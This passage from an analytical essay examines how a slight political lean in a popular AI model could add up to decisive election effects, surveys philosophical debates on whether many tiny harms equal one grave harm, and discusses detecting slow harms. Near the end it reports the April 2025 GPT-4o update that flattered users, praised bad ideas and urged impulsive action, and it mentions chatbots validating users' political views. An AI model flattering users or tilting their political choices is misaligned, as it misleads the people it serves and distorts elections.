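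At $48 to $100 each, 100,000 votes would cost $4.8 million to $10 million, which a presidential campaign could easily afford. Finding enough people willing to listen is harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement for the chatbot, only 73 exchanged at least two messages with it. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 57,000 votes, and that talking to every American on Prolific would produce 5,500. A month of video advertisements would reach 42 million people and produce 21,000 votes.

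Campaigns also experimented with AI text messages in 2026, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Campaigns can text voters uninvited, but a voter still has to read the text and reply before a conversation can begin. People already talk to popular assistants, so the difficulty of getting voters to engage doesn't protect an election from a popular assistant with a political lean.

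### Fading and repetition

The fall from 13 points to 5 in five weeks is a loss of about 17.4% a week. Suppose someone consults a slanted assistant every week, each answer has the same effect, and that share of the accumulated effect fades between answers. The total then levels off at about 5.7 times the effect of one answer (1 ÷ 0.174). An assistant could therefore keep 1 voter in 1,000 on candidate B's side with weekly answers that each switched about 1 voter in 5,700.

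This rough calculation could be too high or too low. The same argument probably loses force with repetition, so the total may level off sooner. But the effect also seems to fade more slowly as time passes. A steady loss of 17% a week would leave almost nothing after five months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues still detected a small effect after five to ten months.

### One assistant or a thousand campaigns

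Suppose again that 100,000 people switch their votes, but each is equally likely to switch in either direction. Count each switch towards B as +1 and each switch towards A as −1. The expected total is zero, and the typical distance from zero, the standard deviation, is the square root of the number of switches:

√100,000 ≈ 316

The margin between the candidates shifts by twice that, or about 632 votes. When all the switches favour B, it shifts by 200,000. The same number of people change their minds in both cases, but the second shift is more than 300 times larger.

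Influence can matter even if it only slightly favours one side. If 51% of the switches favour B and 49% favour A, B gains 2,000 votes on balance, more than six times the typical random change. Four times as many switches would quadruple this gain but only double the typical random change. In a large enough electorate, a small common tilt therefore outweighs any amount of random influence.

In practice, one campaign or one assistant affects many voters at once. Suppose several independent sources together switch 100,000 votes, in equal shares, and each source pushes all its voters towards one randomly chosen candidate.

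| Independent sources | Votes each one switches | Typical net change |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 316 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3,162 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 31,623 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The effects of rival campaigns usually cancel out better than this, because campaigns don't pick sides at random. Each major party has its own, and when one side buys more advertisements, the other can respond. A widely used assistant has no such opponent. If training has left it with a lean, every copy shares it, and users in every state get similar answers to the same question. The candidate this hurts can't respond, because nobody else sees the conversations.

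Competition between assistants reduces the problem only if they favour different sides. If an assistant with 60% of users favours B and one with 40% favours A equally strongly, 60,000 votes switch to B and 40,000 to A, leaving B with a net gain of 20,000. If both favour B, perhaps because their developers trained them on much of the same text, the switched votes don't offset each other.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe a similar risk when people deliberately use AI to persuade. Even if both sides in a contest could use the best models, the companies that supply them could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

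Assistants may also tell people what they want to hear. Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) says researchers warn that chatbots simply validate their users' existing political views. The effects of such flattery on an election would largely cancel out, but one candidate could still gain if their supporters used chatbots more and the flattery made them more likely to vote.

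Plain mistakes can be correlated too. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which chatbots and AI search summaries were about 92 to 95% accurate on most questions about when, where and how to vote. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If wrong answers keep some people from voting, Spanish speakers will lose more votes than others, and so will whichever candidate they prefer.

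### Three presidential elections

An American presidential candidate needs a majority in the Electoral College, where nearly every state gives all its votes to whoever wins there. The result can therefore depend on a few close states. The table shows the three states in each election that would have changed the outcome if the loser had won them. To win a state, the loser needed slightly more than half the margin there to switch, since each switched vote changes the margin by two.

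| Election | Deciding states and margins | Switches needed in total | Switches in those states if 100,000 were spread evenly across the country | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Michigan 10,704; Wisconsin 22,748; Pennsylvania 44,292 | 38,900 | 10,200 | 3.8 per 1,000 voters |
| 2020 | Arizona 10,457; Georgia 11,779; Wisconsin 20,682 | 21,500 | 7,400 | 3.1 per 1,000 voters |
| 2024 | Wisconsin 29,397; Michigan 80,103; Pennsylvania 120,266 | 114,900 | 10,400 | 8.5 per 1,000 voters |

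The last column gives the share of voters who would have had to switch in the hardest of the three states to flip. In 2020, the switches would have produced an Electoral College tie, and the House of Representatives would have chosen the president.

Switching 100,000 votes would have changed the results of 2016 and 2020 only if enough of them had been in the deciding states. Only 7 to 10% of the country's voters lived in those states, so if a lean affected everyone equally, most of the switched votes would have been elsewhere. A lean of 1 in 1,000 would not have reversed any state in the table. It would have come closest in Michigan in 2016, with about 4,800 switches when Hillary Clinton needed about 5,350.

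The lean in the example would not have changed the result of any of the last three presidential elections, even if every voter had used the assistant. A lean three to nine times as strong, depending on the election, could have changed each of them. The 2000 election was much closer. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. A lean of 1 in 1,000 would have switched about 6,000 votes there.

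An assistant also influences many elections at once. Suppose the margins in 435 races for the House of Representatives are spread evenly between 0 and 40 percentage points. A lean of 1 in 1,000 shifts each margin by 0.2 points, and about two races have margins smaller than that. On average, the favoured party would have won one of those two anyway, so the lean changes the winner of about one race. One seat rarely decides who controls the House, but the same party would gain from the lean at every election until somebody corrected it.

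These margins also cast doubt on the cost estimates. At $100 per persuaded voter, getting enough voters to switch to tie the 2020 election would have cost about $2.1 million. Both sides spent many times that. Either their efforts largely cancelled out, or persuading a voter in a close presidential race costs far more than it appears to in a survey experiment.

### Experiments on millions of people

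The best evidence that tiny effects can add up comes from an experiment on Facebook. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, the company showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. About 600,000 others saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw nothing. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared the groups using public voting records and estimated that the reminder with pictures brought 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through the influence of their friends. The version without pictures had no detectable effect on voting.

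The direct effect comes to 1 user in 1,000, the same rate as in the example. A single message on a widely used platform can evidently change behaviour at that rate, and an experiment that follows only the people who saw it may miss most of the effect. But persuading people to vote, which most of them already think they should do, is easier than persuading them to change sides. The reminder also favoured no party, so Facebook could have tilted the election only by showing it mostly to one side's supporters.

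Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) reported in *Social influence and political mobilization* that a repeat of the experiment in 2012 again produced a significant increase in voting. They had reason to expect a smaller effect, because such messages usually influence voters less in major elections, when voters hear from many sources.

Facebook also tested whether it could affect people's moods. For a week in January 2012, it hid some of the emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. When it hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* and argued that even effects this small could matter across so many users. The experiment partly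 supports this argument, because all the changes came from one company's decision and so pushed people the same way. It is less clear whether anyone felt worse, because word choice is a poor measure of mood.

Experiments of this kind are rare partly because they raise ethical concerns. Ferrara and Yang (2015) point out in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* that researchers have to manipulate what huge numbers of people see without knowing how it will affect them. A company that secretly gave half its users a slanted assistant before an election could measure the effect precisely, but only by subjecting those users to the manipulation that people fear.

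The evidence from political advertising is less dramatic. Critics said that field experiments tested too little advertising to matter, and one pollster compared them to studying the effect of a single potato chip on health. In response, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues studied an entire campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023). Over the eight months before the 2020 election, a left-leaning organisation called Acronym spent $8.9 million on digital advertisements against Donald Trump in five closely contested states. The study covered 2 million voters with no firm allegiance, most of whom paid little attention to politics. Acronym targeted about 1.7 million of them with an average of 754 advertisements each, and the rest formed the control group.

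Acronym's campaign had no overall effect on turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, and the difference between these effects was only just statistically significant. Each group contained about half a million people. If they all saw the advertisements and voted the way they leaned, Biden gained about 2,100 votes and Trump lost about 1,500. Biden's narrowest margin in the five states was 10,457 votes.

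Aggarwal and colleagues could not measure whether anyone switched candidates, because voting records show who voted but not for whom. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which Florida postal districts would see Democratic advertisements in 2018 and comparing official results. People saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times, and the effects were very small.

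These results give strong reason to doubt that a campaign can win an election just by producing more content. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook advertisements in 2016 affected turnout enough to change the outcome. The results are weaker evidence about assistants, because people in contested states already see so much political advertising that a little more has almost no effect. People also mostly try to ignore advertisements, which they don't do with answers they have asked for.

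### The sceptics and the replies

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. AI can produce more false content, but the internet already holds far more than people read, and demand limits how much of it they consume. AI can make the content more convincing, but propagandists could already produce convincing material when they wanted to, and polish can make a message look less authentic. AI can also personalise the content, but according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of their argument, a propagandist still needs a way to deliver each message, and most recipients pay no attention.

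Events have given some support to those who doubt that small effects add up. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI mainly to reinforce existing habits. They think that even if AI is widely used, most people will still see little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to produce.

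The record of 2024 rules out large effects, but it is much weaker evidence about small ones, because polls often miss the final margin by two points or more. A lean that shifted the margin by 0.2 points would have gone unnoticed, even in a race that it decided.

The argument about demand works best against content that has to compete for attention, such as fake news articles and automated posts. It works less well for assistants, because users ask for what the assistant writes. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) makes the related argument that the impact of digital content depends on how many people see it as well as on how persuasive it is. Exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness. One video may be twice as persuasive as another, but it can easily have a thousand times as many viewers.

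Few people ask assistants about politics, which may limit the total effect, and the 8% in Pew's survey supports this. That figure could rise as people get used to asking assistants about everything else. Users also may not discount what a machine tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive in experiments.

The sceptics' best remaining argument is that voters who don't ask an assistant will ask someone else. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the effect of AI persuasion depends on what it replaces, and much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading. If people replace a partisan newspaper with an assistant that has a slight political lean, each may be less misled than before.

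Even so, the effect on the election can grow. Suppose half the voters read newspapers that switch 1 reader in 100 to candidate A, and the other half read newspapers that switch 1 in 100 to candidate B. Among 100 million voters, a million votes switch, but the result stays the same. Now suppose everyone uses one assistant instead, and it switches only 1 voter in 1,000, always towards B. It sways a tenth as many voters as the newspapers did, but B gains 100,000 votes. A developer that compared the assistant with a typical newspaper would call it an improvement, because it is less likely to sway each reader.

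## Whether many tiny harms can equal one great harm

To compare many small harms with a severity floor of thousands of deaths, a developer would need to know whether any number of small harms can be as bad as those deaths. It could know exactly how its assistant affected every user and still not know this. Some philosophers deny that an effect too small to notice is a harm at all. Others accept that minor harms are real but deny that any number of them, spread over different people, can outweigh one person's death.

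### Harms too small to notice

In 1975, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 baked beans. If each bandit takes one villager's plate, each has harmed someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, the villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can say that nobody would have noticed his theft. Glover rejected this excuse. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, he held that each act should count as a fraction of the total harm rather than as zero. Each bandit takes 100 beans in both cases, so he does the same amount of harm.

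Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, adapted the beans example to pain. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times on his victim's machine. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end he is in severe pain. Then the torturers change their routine, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers and thought them just as guilty as under the old routine.

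A missing bean is missing whether or not anyone notices, but it is less clear that a pain can get worse without the sufferer being able to tell. Parfit argued that it can. If it couldn't, the pain after each imperceptible turn of the torturer's switch would be no worse than the pain before it. After a thousand turns, severe pain would then be no worse than the mild pain the victim started with, which is absurd. Avoiding this conclusion requires either accepting imperceptible increases in pain or denying that "no worse than" carries over from step to step. Parfit accepted the increases, and thought a person could mind a pain slightly more without noticing the change.

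Parfit knew that many readers would disagree, so he also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on imperceptible pain. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what puts an act in the set. A torturer whose act made no difference can say that it was not among the acts that did the harm. Parfit had tried to define the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Otherwise the dancer Fred Astaire would belong to every group of murderers, since the victim would have lived if the murderers and Astaire had all acted differently. But Nefsky points out that Parfit later admitted that his definition left out the acts he wanted to condemn.

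In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought the effects of single acts were enough. One of his reasons was a story in which a torturer's visiting nephew presses the button once, when the machines are already half primed. His uncle says lightning primed them, but he may be lying, and other torturers may have done it. The nephew acts alone if it was lightning and with a group if it was other torturers. Since the victims suffer the same extra pain either way, Parfit thought the objection to pressing the button must be the same.

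An AI developer is more like the nephew than the Harmless Torturers. A developer whose assistant leaves every user very slightly worse off may also be acting alone, through a single decision that affects everyone. If the harm makes that decision wrong, it must be because of what the decision does to the users, not because the developer belongs to a group.

### Whether some act must make a felt difference

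Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have a particular problem with the Harmless Torturers. If no single torturer makes a difference, no single torturer's act has bad results. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that pain can increase imperceptibly, but he argues that consequentialists can solve this problem even if it doesn't.

Kagan imagines a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, who says he is not in pain when no switches are on but says he is when all of them are. If no two neighbouring settings felt different, he would give the same answer at every setting, and would still say "no" at the thousandth. Since his answer changes, at least one switch must make a difference to how he feels. The difference may be slight. For example, he might report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10, and he might miss the change if he compared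 only those two settings.

Nobody knows which switches matter, so each torturer risks making the pain worse. Kagan shows how to count such risks by describing a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the order. But a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, which is an expected effect of one chicken. A small chance of a large effect can therefore count for as much as a small effect that is certain.

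Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that a change in the victim's answer doesn't show that the last switch caused it. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, a 2013 blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, quotes her example of a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Once the voltage is close enough to one kilovolt, a mechanical or environmental disturbance may change the display at any moment, so it would be wrong to say that the display would not have changed without the last increase. The victim's answer might change in the same way, and then no single torturer would have made the difference.

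*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) gives two answers. First, if we hold the disturbance fixed, there must be some lowest voltage at which the display would have changed, so one of the increases was necessary, even if it was not the last. Second, a boundary that looks blurred usually has an underlying scale. Nobody can say exactly when a fish stock stops being "healthy", but each fish taken can leave the stock a little less able to recover.

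The second answer is more useful for a safety framework. If flattery from an assistant weakens people's judgement, the developer needs to know how much worse a user's judgement has become, not the point at which the user becomes gullible. But this answer brings back the very small harms that Kagan hoped to do without, because a slight loss of judgement may be real and still escape notice.

Nefsky (2016) argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Many voters seem to assume this, since few imagine that their ballot will decide the result. She thinks the resulting duties are loose. For example, people should often enough choose not to drive, but no particular trip need be wrong. Such a duty would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, since a developer could always promise to hold back a different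 one.

The developer's position is simpler than the driver's because the developer controls every answer its assistant gives, whereas a driver controls only one car among millions. If a thousand flattering answers damage a user's judgement, even though no single answer does, the developer is like one of the original torturers, each of whom turned one victim's switch a thousand times. The developer should therefore assess what a year of use does to a person, not what one answer does.

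### Headaches, dust specks and lives

Each of the torturers' victims ends up in severe pain, so one can condemn the torturers without deciding whether small harms to different people add up. Cases in which nobody ends up badly off are harder.

Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms*, published in 1997, imagines a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches. The headaches will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Norcross argues that if there are enough headaches, the death is the lesser evil. His argument needs three premises:

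- For any serious harm, there is a slightly lesser harm that is worse overall if enough people suffer it.
- Steps of this kind lead all the way down from death to a mild headache.
- The comparisons carry over: when one outcome is worse than a second, and the second worse than a third, the first is worse than the third as well.

For example, one death might be less bad than ten people losing the use of all their limbs, and those ten cases less bad than a hundred people losing the use of their legs. Norcross adds that people already accept trades of this kind. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most drivers don't think their governments must impose one, even though each driver gains only convenience from the higher limit.

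Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reached a similar conclusion. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), he asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. Written out, 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Yudkowsky would choose the torture. In a later essay, he defended this choice by comparing fifty years of torture for one person with one second less for each of a googol people (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Nearly everyone would prefer the first. Repeating this step, with a slightly milder harm to vastly more people each time, eventually leads to the dust specks.

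Critics of such arguments usually deny either that every step is possible or that the steps can be chained together. If a good life matters more than any amount of comfort, then somewhere on the list there is a harm that no number of slightly lesser harms can outweigh. That is hard to accept, because each of those lesser harms is almost as bad. Other critics think each comparison is only approximate, so errors could build up over a long chain until the first and last items can't be compared in the way the argument requires. This is also hard to accept, since people rely on such chains whenever they rank more than two options. Both sides face difficulties, and a developer shouldn't write its framework as if the debate were settled.

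Even if Norcross and Yudkowsky are right, they have shown only that some number of small harms is large enough to equal one great harm. That number may exceed the number of people alive. If each step down the list multiplies the number of people by ten, seven steps lead from one death to 10 million headaches, and twenty steps lead to 100 billion billion. An assistant with 700 million users could cause the first number of headaches but not the second. Setting a severity floor requires knowing how many small harms equal one great harm, and the argument from small steps doesn't establish that number.

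At the other extreme, the American philosopher John Taurek refused to add up even equal harms. Munoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, explains that for Taurek, five people's headaches are not worse than a sixth person's, and the survival of five people is not better than the survival of one other person. OpenAI's definition of severe harm conflicts with this view, since it requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The open question for a safety framework is whether small harms can add up to the same level.

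### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known case against letting many small harms outweigh one great harm in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under fallen equipment in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and Jones's injuries won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the colleagues should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

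Scanlon's reason is that people have to be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match, and that objection gets no stronger because other viewers share it. If the viewers' annoyance is added up instead, a large enough audience will outweigh Jones's agony, and most people think any method with this result is mistaken.

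Scanlon's case gives a developer good reason not to treat a billion annoyances as a disaster, but not a reason to ignore them. Whether the developer should act depends on who would lose if it did. If it delays a model for two weeks to remove a fault, most users lose very little. The people harmed by the fault may also lose very little, but the delay puts no one in Jones's position. If the model is a medical assistant that would save lives during those two weeks, however, the people who need it are in Jones's position, and the people who would suffer small harms from the fault are like the viewers.

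This affects how to interpret safety frameworks that exclude diffuse harms. Someone who agrees with Scanlon can deny that a slight loss to everyone is as bad as a thousand deaths and still hold that the developer must fix the fault before release.

### Claims strong enough to compete

Many people agree with Scanlon about the football match but would let numbers decide between, say, one death and a thousand cases of paralysis. Alex Voorhoeve, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), proposed a rule that fits both reactions. One may add up people's claims to be spared a harm only if each claim is "relevant", meaning strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.

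Under Voorhoeve's test, whether a smaller harm counts against a greater one depends on what a person could permissibly do to spare herself the smaller harm. A woman who could either save a stranger's life or save her own legs from paralysis may choose her legs, but she may not let the stranger die to spare herself a headache. Claims to avoid paralysis therefore count against a claim to avoid death, and enough of them can outweigh it, but claims to avoid a headache don't count against it, however many there are.

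Patrick Tomlin, in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), objected that rules of this kind behave strangely when people on the same side have claims of different strengths, because adding the same claim to both sides can reverse the answer. Suppose a broken leg is serious enough to count against a lost hand, and a lost hand against a death, but a broken leg is too minor to count against a death. Under these rules, a rescuer who can either save one person's hand or spare a thousand people a broken leg should spare the thousand. Now add one dying person to each side, so that she will save exactly one life whatever she does. The broken legs no longer count, because there is a death on the other side. The hand also has a death on the other side, but it still counts, so she should now save the hand and the life on that side, and leave a thousand people with broken legs.

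A developer could run into this problem whenever it assessed several risks together. It might be choosing between two versions of an assistant based on minor harms, then find that both versions would also cause the same small number of deaths. The minor harms would then no longer affect the choice. The developer could avoid this in simple cases by comparing the versions only where they differ. But Voorhoeve's rule doesn't include this step, and someone would have to work out when ignoring shared harms is allowed.

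### Harm and the risk of harm

So far, each person's harm has been certain, but many diffuse harms are small per person only because each person is unlikely to suffer them. If each of a billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the danger to each is tiny, but about a thousand people will die.

Parfit thought it a plain mistake to ignore such chances when they affect many people or recur many times. He imagined engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million or less. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days. He also observed that small chances are harder to dismiss than small effects, because one can plausibly say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance.

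An expected 1,000 deaths among the billion people can describe two very different situations. If each person runs a separate one-in-a-million risk, as with a rare side effect of a drug, the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. If they all share a single one-in-a-million risk of a failure that kills everyone, in all likelihood nobody will die. Diffuse harm from an assistant is usually of the first kind, so the developer can be nearly certain that someone will be hurt, without knowing who.

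Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses risk to argue again that headaches can outweigh a death. He argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. He also argues that it is better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for twenty-four hours. He concludes that it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have the headache. Unlike the argument from small steps, this one gives a specific number of headaches that would outweigh a death, and a popular assistant has more users than that.

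An opponent can reply that Norcross judges the two steps by different standards. He judges the first by its outcome, in which five people are dead, and the second by the choice each person would make beforehand, when death is only a remote possibility. Someone who considered only outcomes would reject the second step, because on Scanlon's view five deaths are worse than any number of headaches. Someone who considered only each person's chances would reject the first, because one person facing certain death has a far stronger complaint than anyone facing a one-in-a-million risk.

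But opponents of aggregation then have to judge an act either by its outcomes or by each person's chances, and both options have problems. Joe Horton argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) that no rule like Voorhoeve's can deal adequately with risk. Suppose a drug would cure a million people's migraines but is certain to kill one of them at random. Many people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to be rid of a bad migraine. A rule based on outcomes forbids the drug even if all of them want it, because migraines don't count against a death. A rule based on chances allows the drug, but forbids it if the doctor learns the victim's name before handing out the pills, although exactly as many people would be cured and killed. Horton concludes that one should add up all harms, large and small.

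In the doctoral thesis *One by one*, which remains sceptical of aggregation, Steuwer argues that a person's complaint is weaker if there is an objective chance that she won't be harmed, but not merely because nobody knows who will be. This distinction matters for AI systems. If an assistant's replies lead 7,000 of its 700 million users to seriously injure themselves, the average risk is a negligible 1 in 100,000. But if all 7,000 belong to a group of a million users who were already in crisis, the risk within that group is 1 in 143 and the risk to everyone else is zero. A developer can't justify the assistant to the people in crisis by quoting the average.

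### What each theory implies for a severity floor

A minimum severity measured in deaths or grave injuries applies differently to the three kinds of diffuse harm, depending on which theory of aggregation the people who set it accept.

| Theory | Slight harm to nearly everyone | Grave injury to a few among many users | Small pushes that change a collective outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all harms (Norcross, Yudkowsky) | Reaches the floor if enough people are affected | Counts the same as those injuries in one disaster | Depends on the total harm the new outcome does |
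| Compare people one at a time (Scanlon) | Never reaches the floor | Counts, unless each user's low risk weakens the complaint | Depends on how badly the outcome hurts the worst-off person |
| Add only relevant claims (Voorhoeve) | Never reaches the floor, but can justify a cheap repair | Counts, with the same doubt about risk | Depends on whether enough people are seriously hurt |

The theories disagree most about slight harm to nearly everyone. Flattery might, for example, leave each of 700 million users a little worse at judging their own work. A developer using Norcross's method could ask what risk of death a typical user would accept to be rid of the effect. If the answer is one in a million, as Norcross assumes for the day-long headache, the total harm is as bad as 700 deaths. If it is one in 100,000, the total is as bad as 7,000 deaths and reaches OpenAI's floor. Scanlon and Voorhoeve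 would reject this conversion because nobody actually dies.

Even someone who adds up all harms need not treat every dollar lost as equally harmful. Losses of $300 each among 700 million people total $210 billion, as do losses of $100,000 each among 2.1 million people, many of whom would lose their homes. Losing $100,000 would harm most people far more than losing $300 each would harm 333 people combined. A threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars therefore overstates the harm of small losses compared with large ones. A developer could correct for this by giving more weight to losses that take a larger share of a person's income.

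Rare grave injuries cause less disagreement. The 7,000 people who injure themselves are hurt as badly as the victims of an explosion, and living in different cities doesn't weaken their claims. The remaining dispute is whether the low risk to each user beforehand excuses the developer. That excuse is weak when the developer could find out who is most at risk. So when the injuries are grave, none of these theories gives much support to a rule that counts only harm from a single incident. The same applies to the deaths that regulators once hoped to predict from collective radiation dose, which would matter if they occurred, though it is uncertain whether they do.

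Aggregation matters least when many small influences change one outcome. In the example of the 100 million voters, the harm is whatever follows from B's victory, not the switched votes themselves, so nobody has to decide how many switched votes equal a death. If B's government starts a war, the deaths count under every theory in the table. If B only leaves each citizen slightly poorer, the dispute about small harms returns, but it concerns B's policies and not the assistant's effect on each voter.

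The developer instead needs to know the chance that its lean will decide the result. Parfit made the same calculation for a single voter, taking the chance of casting the deciding vote in a presidential election to be about one in 100 million at a time when there were 200 million Americans. Voting was then worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting. The lean is much more likely to decide the result than one vote is. Suppose it shifts the margin by 200,000 votes toward B, and the margin without it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 million votes for A and 5 million for B. The chance that A would have won by less than 200,000 votes is then 2%.

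That estimate holds only if the developer knows nothing more about the race. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another of Chappell's posts, Mark Budolfson raised this objection to calculations like Kagan's. A shopper may know that suppliers keep large reserves, which makes her purchase much less likely than average to change an order. Similarly, a developer can put the chance well below 2% if reliable polls show A ahead by 4 million votes, and should put it well above 2% if they show a tie.

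The old puzzle about acts that make no difference returns when several developers share the blame. Suppose three companies' assistants each switch 60,000 votes from candidate A to candidate B, and B needs slightly more than 90,000 switched votes to win. No company can change the result alone. In his 1988 draft, Parfit argued that each agent in such a case should still aim for the better outcome if there is any chance that enough others will too. Leaving aside the cost of the repair, a company that removes its assistant's lean can't make the result worse. If one other company does the same, only 60,000 votes switch and A wins.

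## Whether slow harm can be detected and reversed in time

Developers that, like OpenAI, leave slow and repairable harms out of their safety frameworks are counting on being able to deal with them after release. But people can repair a harm in time only if someone notices it, investigators trace it to the model, a remedy exists, and those who can apply it want to. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met in time, the chance of meeting all four would be 41%.

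### Looking for a tenth of a percentage point

Take the assistant that switches 1 voter in 1,000 to candidate B. To detect its effect in a randomised experiment, researchers would need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where p is the share voting for B and d is the gap the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.001,

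n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.84 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,920,000

Published studies are far smaller. The table applies the same formula to three of them, as if each had split its participants into two equal groups and compared vote shares. The figure for Facebook's 2010 experiment comes from the 0.17-point standard error that Bond and colleagues reported for turnout. Although that experiment covered 61 million people, its control group had only 613,096, and the researchers matched 6.3 million users to voting records.

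| Study | Participants | Smallest gap it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, American experiment | 2,306 | 5.8 points |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | 2.8 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 1.0 point |
| Facebook, 2010 | 61 million | 0.5 points |
| Needed for the example | 7.84 million | 0.1 points |

Researchers need fewer people if they ask everyone beforehand how they plan to vote. If 95% then vote as they said they would, the number needed falls by about four-fifths, to 745,000 per group. In total, that is still about 19 times as many people as took part in the largest AI persuasion study.

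### Surveys before and after release

A developer can't solve this by polling voters before and after it releases a model. Suppose it polled all 100 million voters, so that there was no sampling error, and found that support for B had risen from 49.0% to 50.3% in six months. Those months also included an election campaign, and perhaps a scandal or a rise in prices. The assistant contributed a tenth of a point to the 1.3-point rise, but the poll can't separate its effect from the others. The same would be true if support for B had fallen.

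Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem either, because people choose whether to use an assistant. If its users were already 5 points more favourable to B, researchers would have to correct for that difference to within 0.1 points to detect the effect.

Only the developer can assign users to different versions at random. It also has records of which version each person used, what they asked, how the assistant replied and what information it stored about them. Outside researchers can test an assistant for bias with their own questions, but they don't know what real users ask or how personalisation changes the answers.

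The developer doesn't know how anyone voted. It could learn from public records who turned out, but it would have to ask people whom they chose. Linking millions of private conversations to political choices would also create the kind of database a manipulator would want, which is a good reason to do such research only with volunteers and outside supervision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

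The best-documented case of a developer reversing a harmful change concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

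OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update also liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because of the good results with users.

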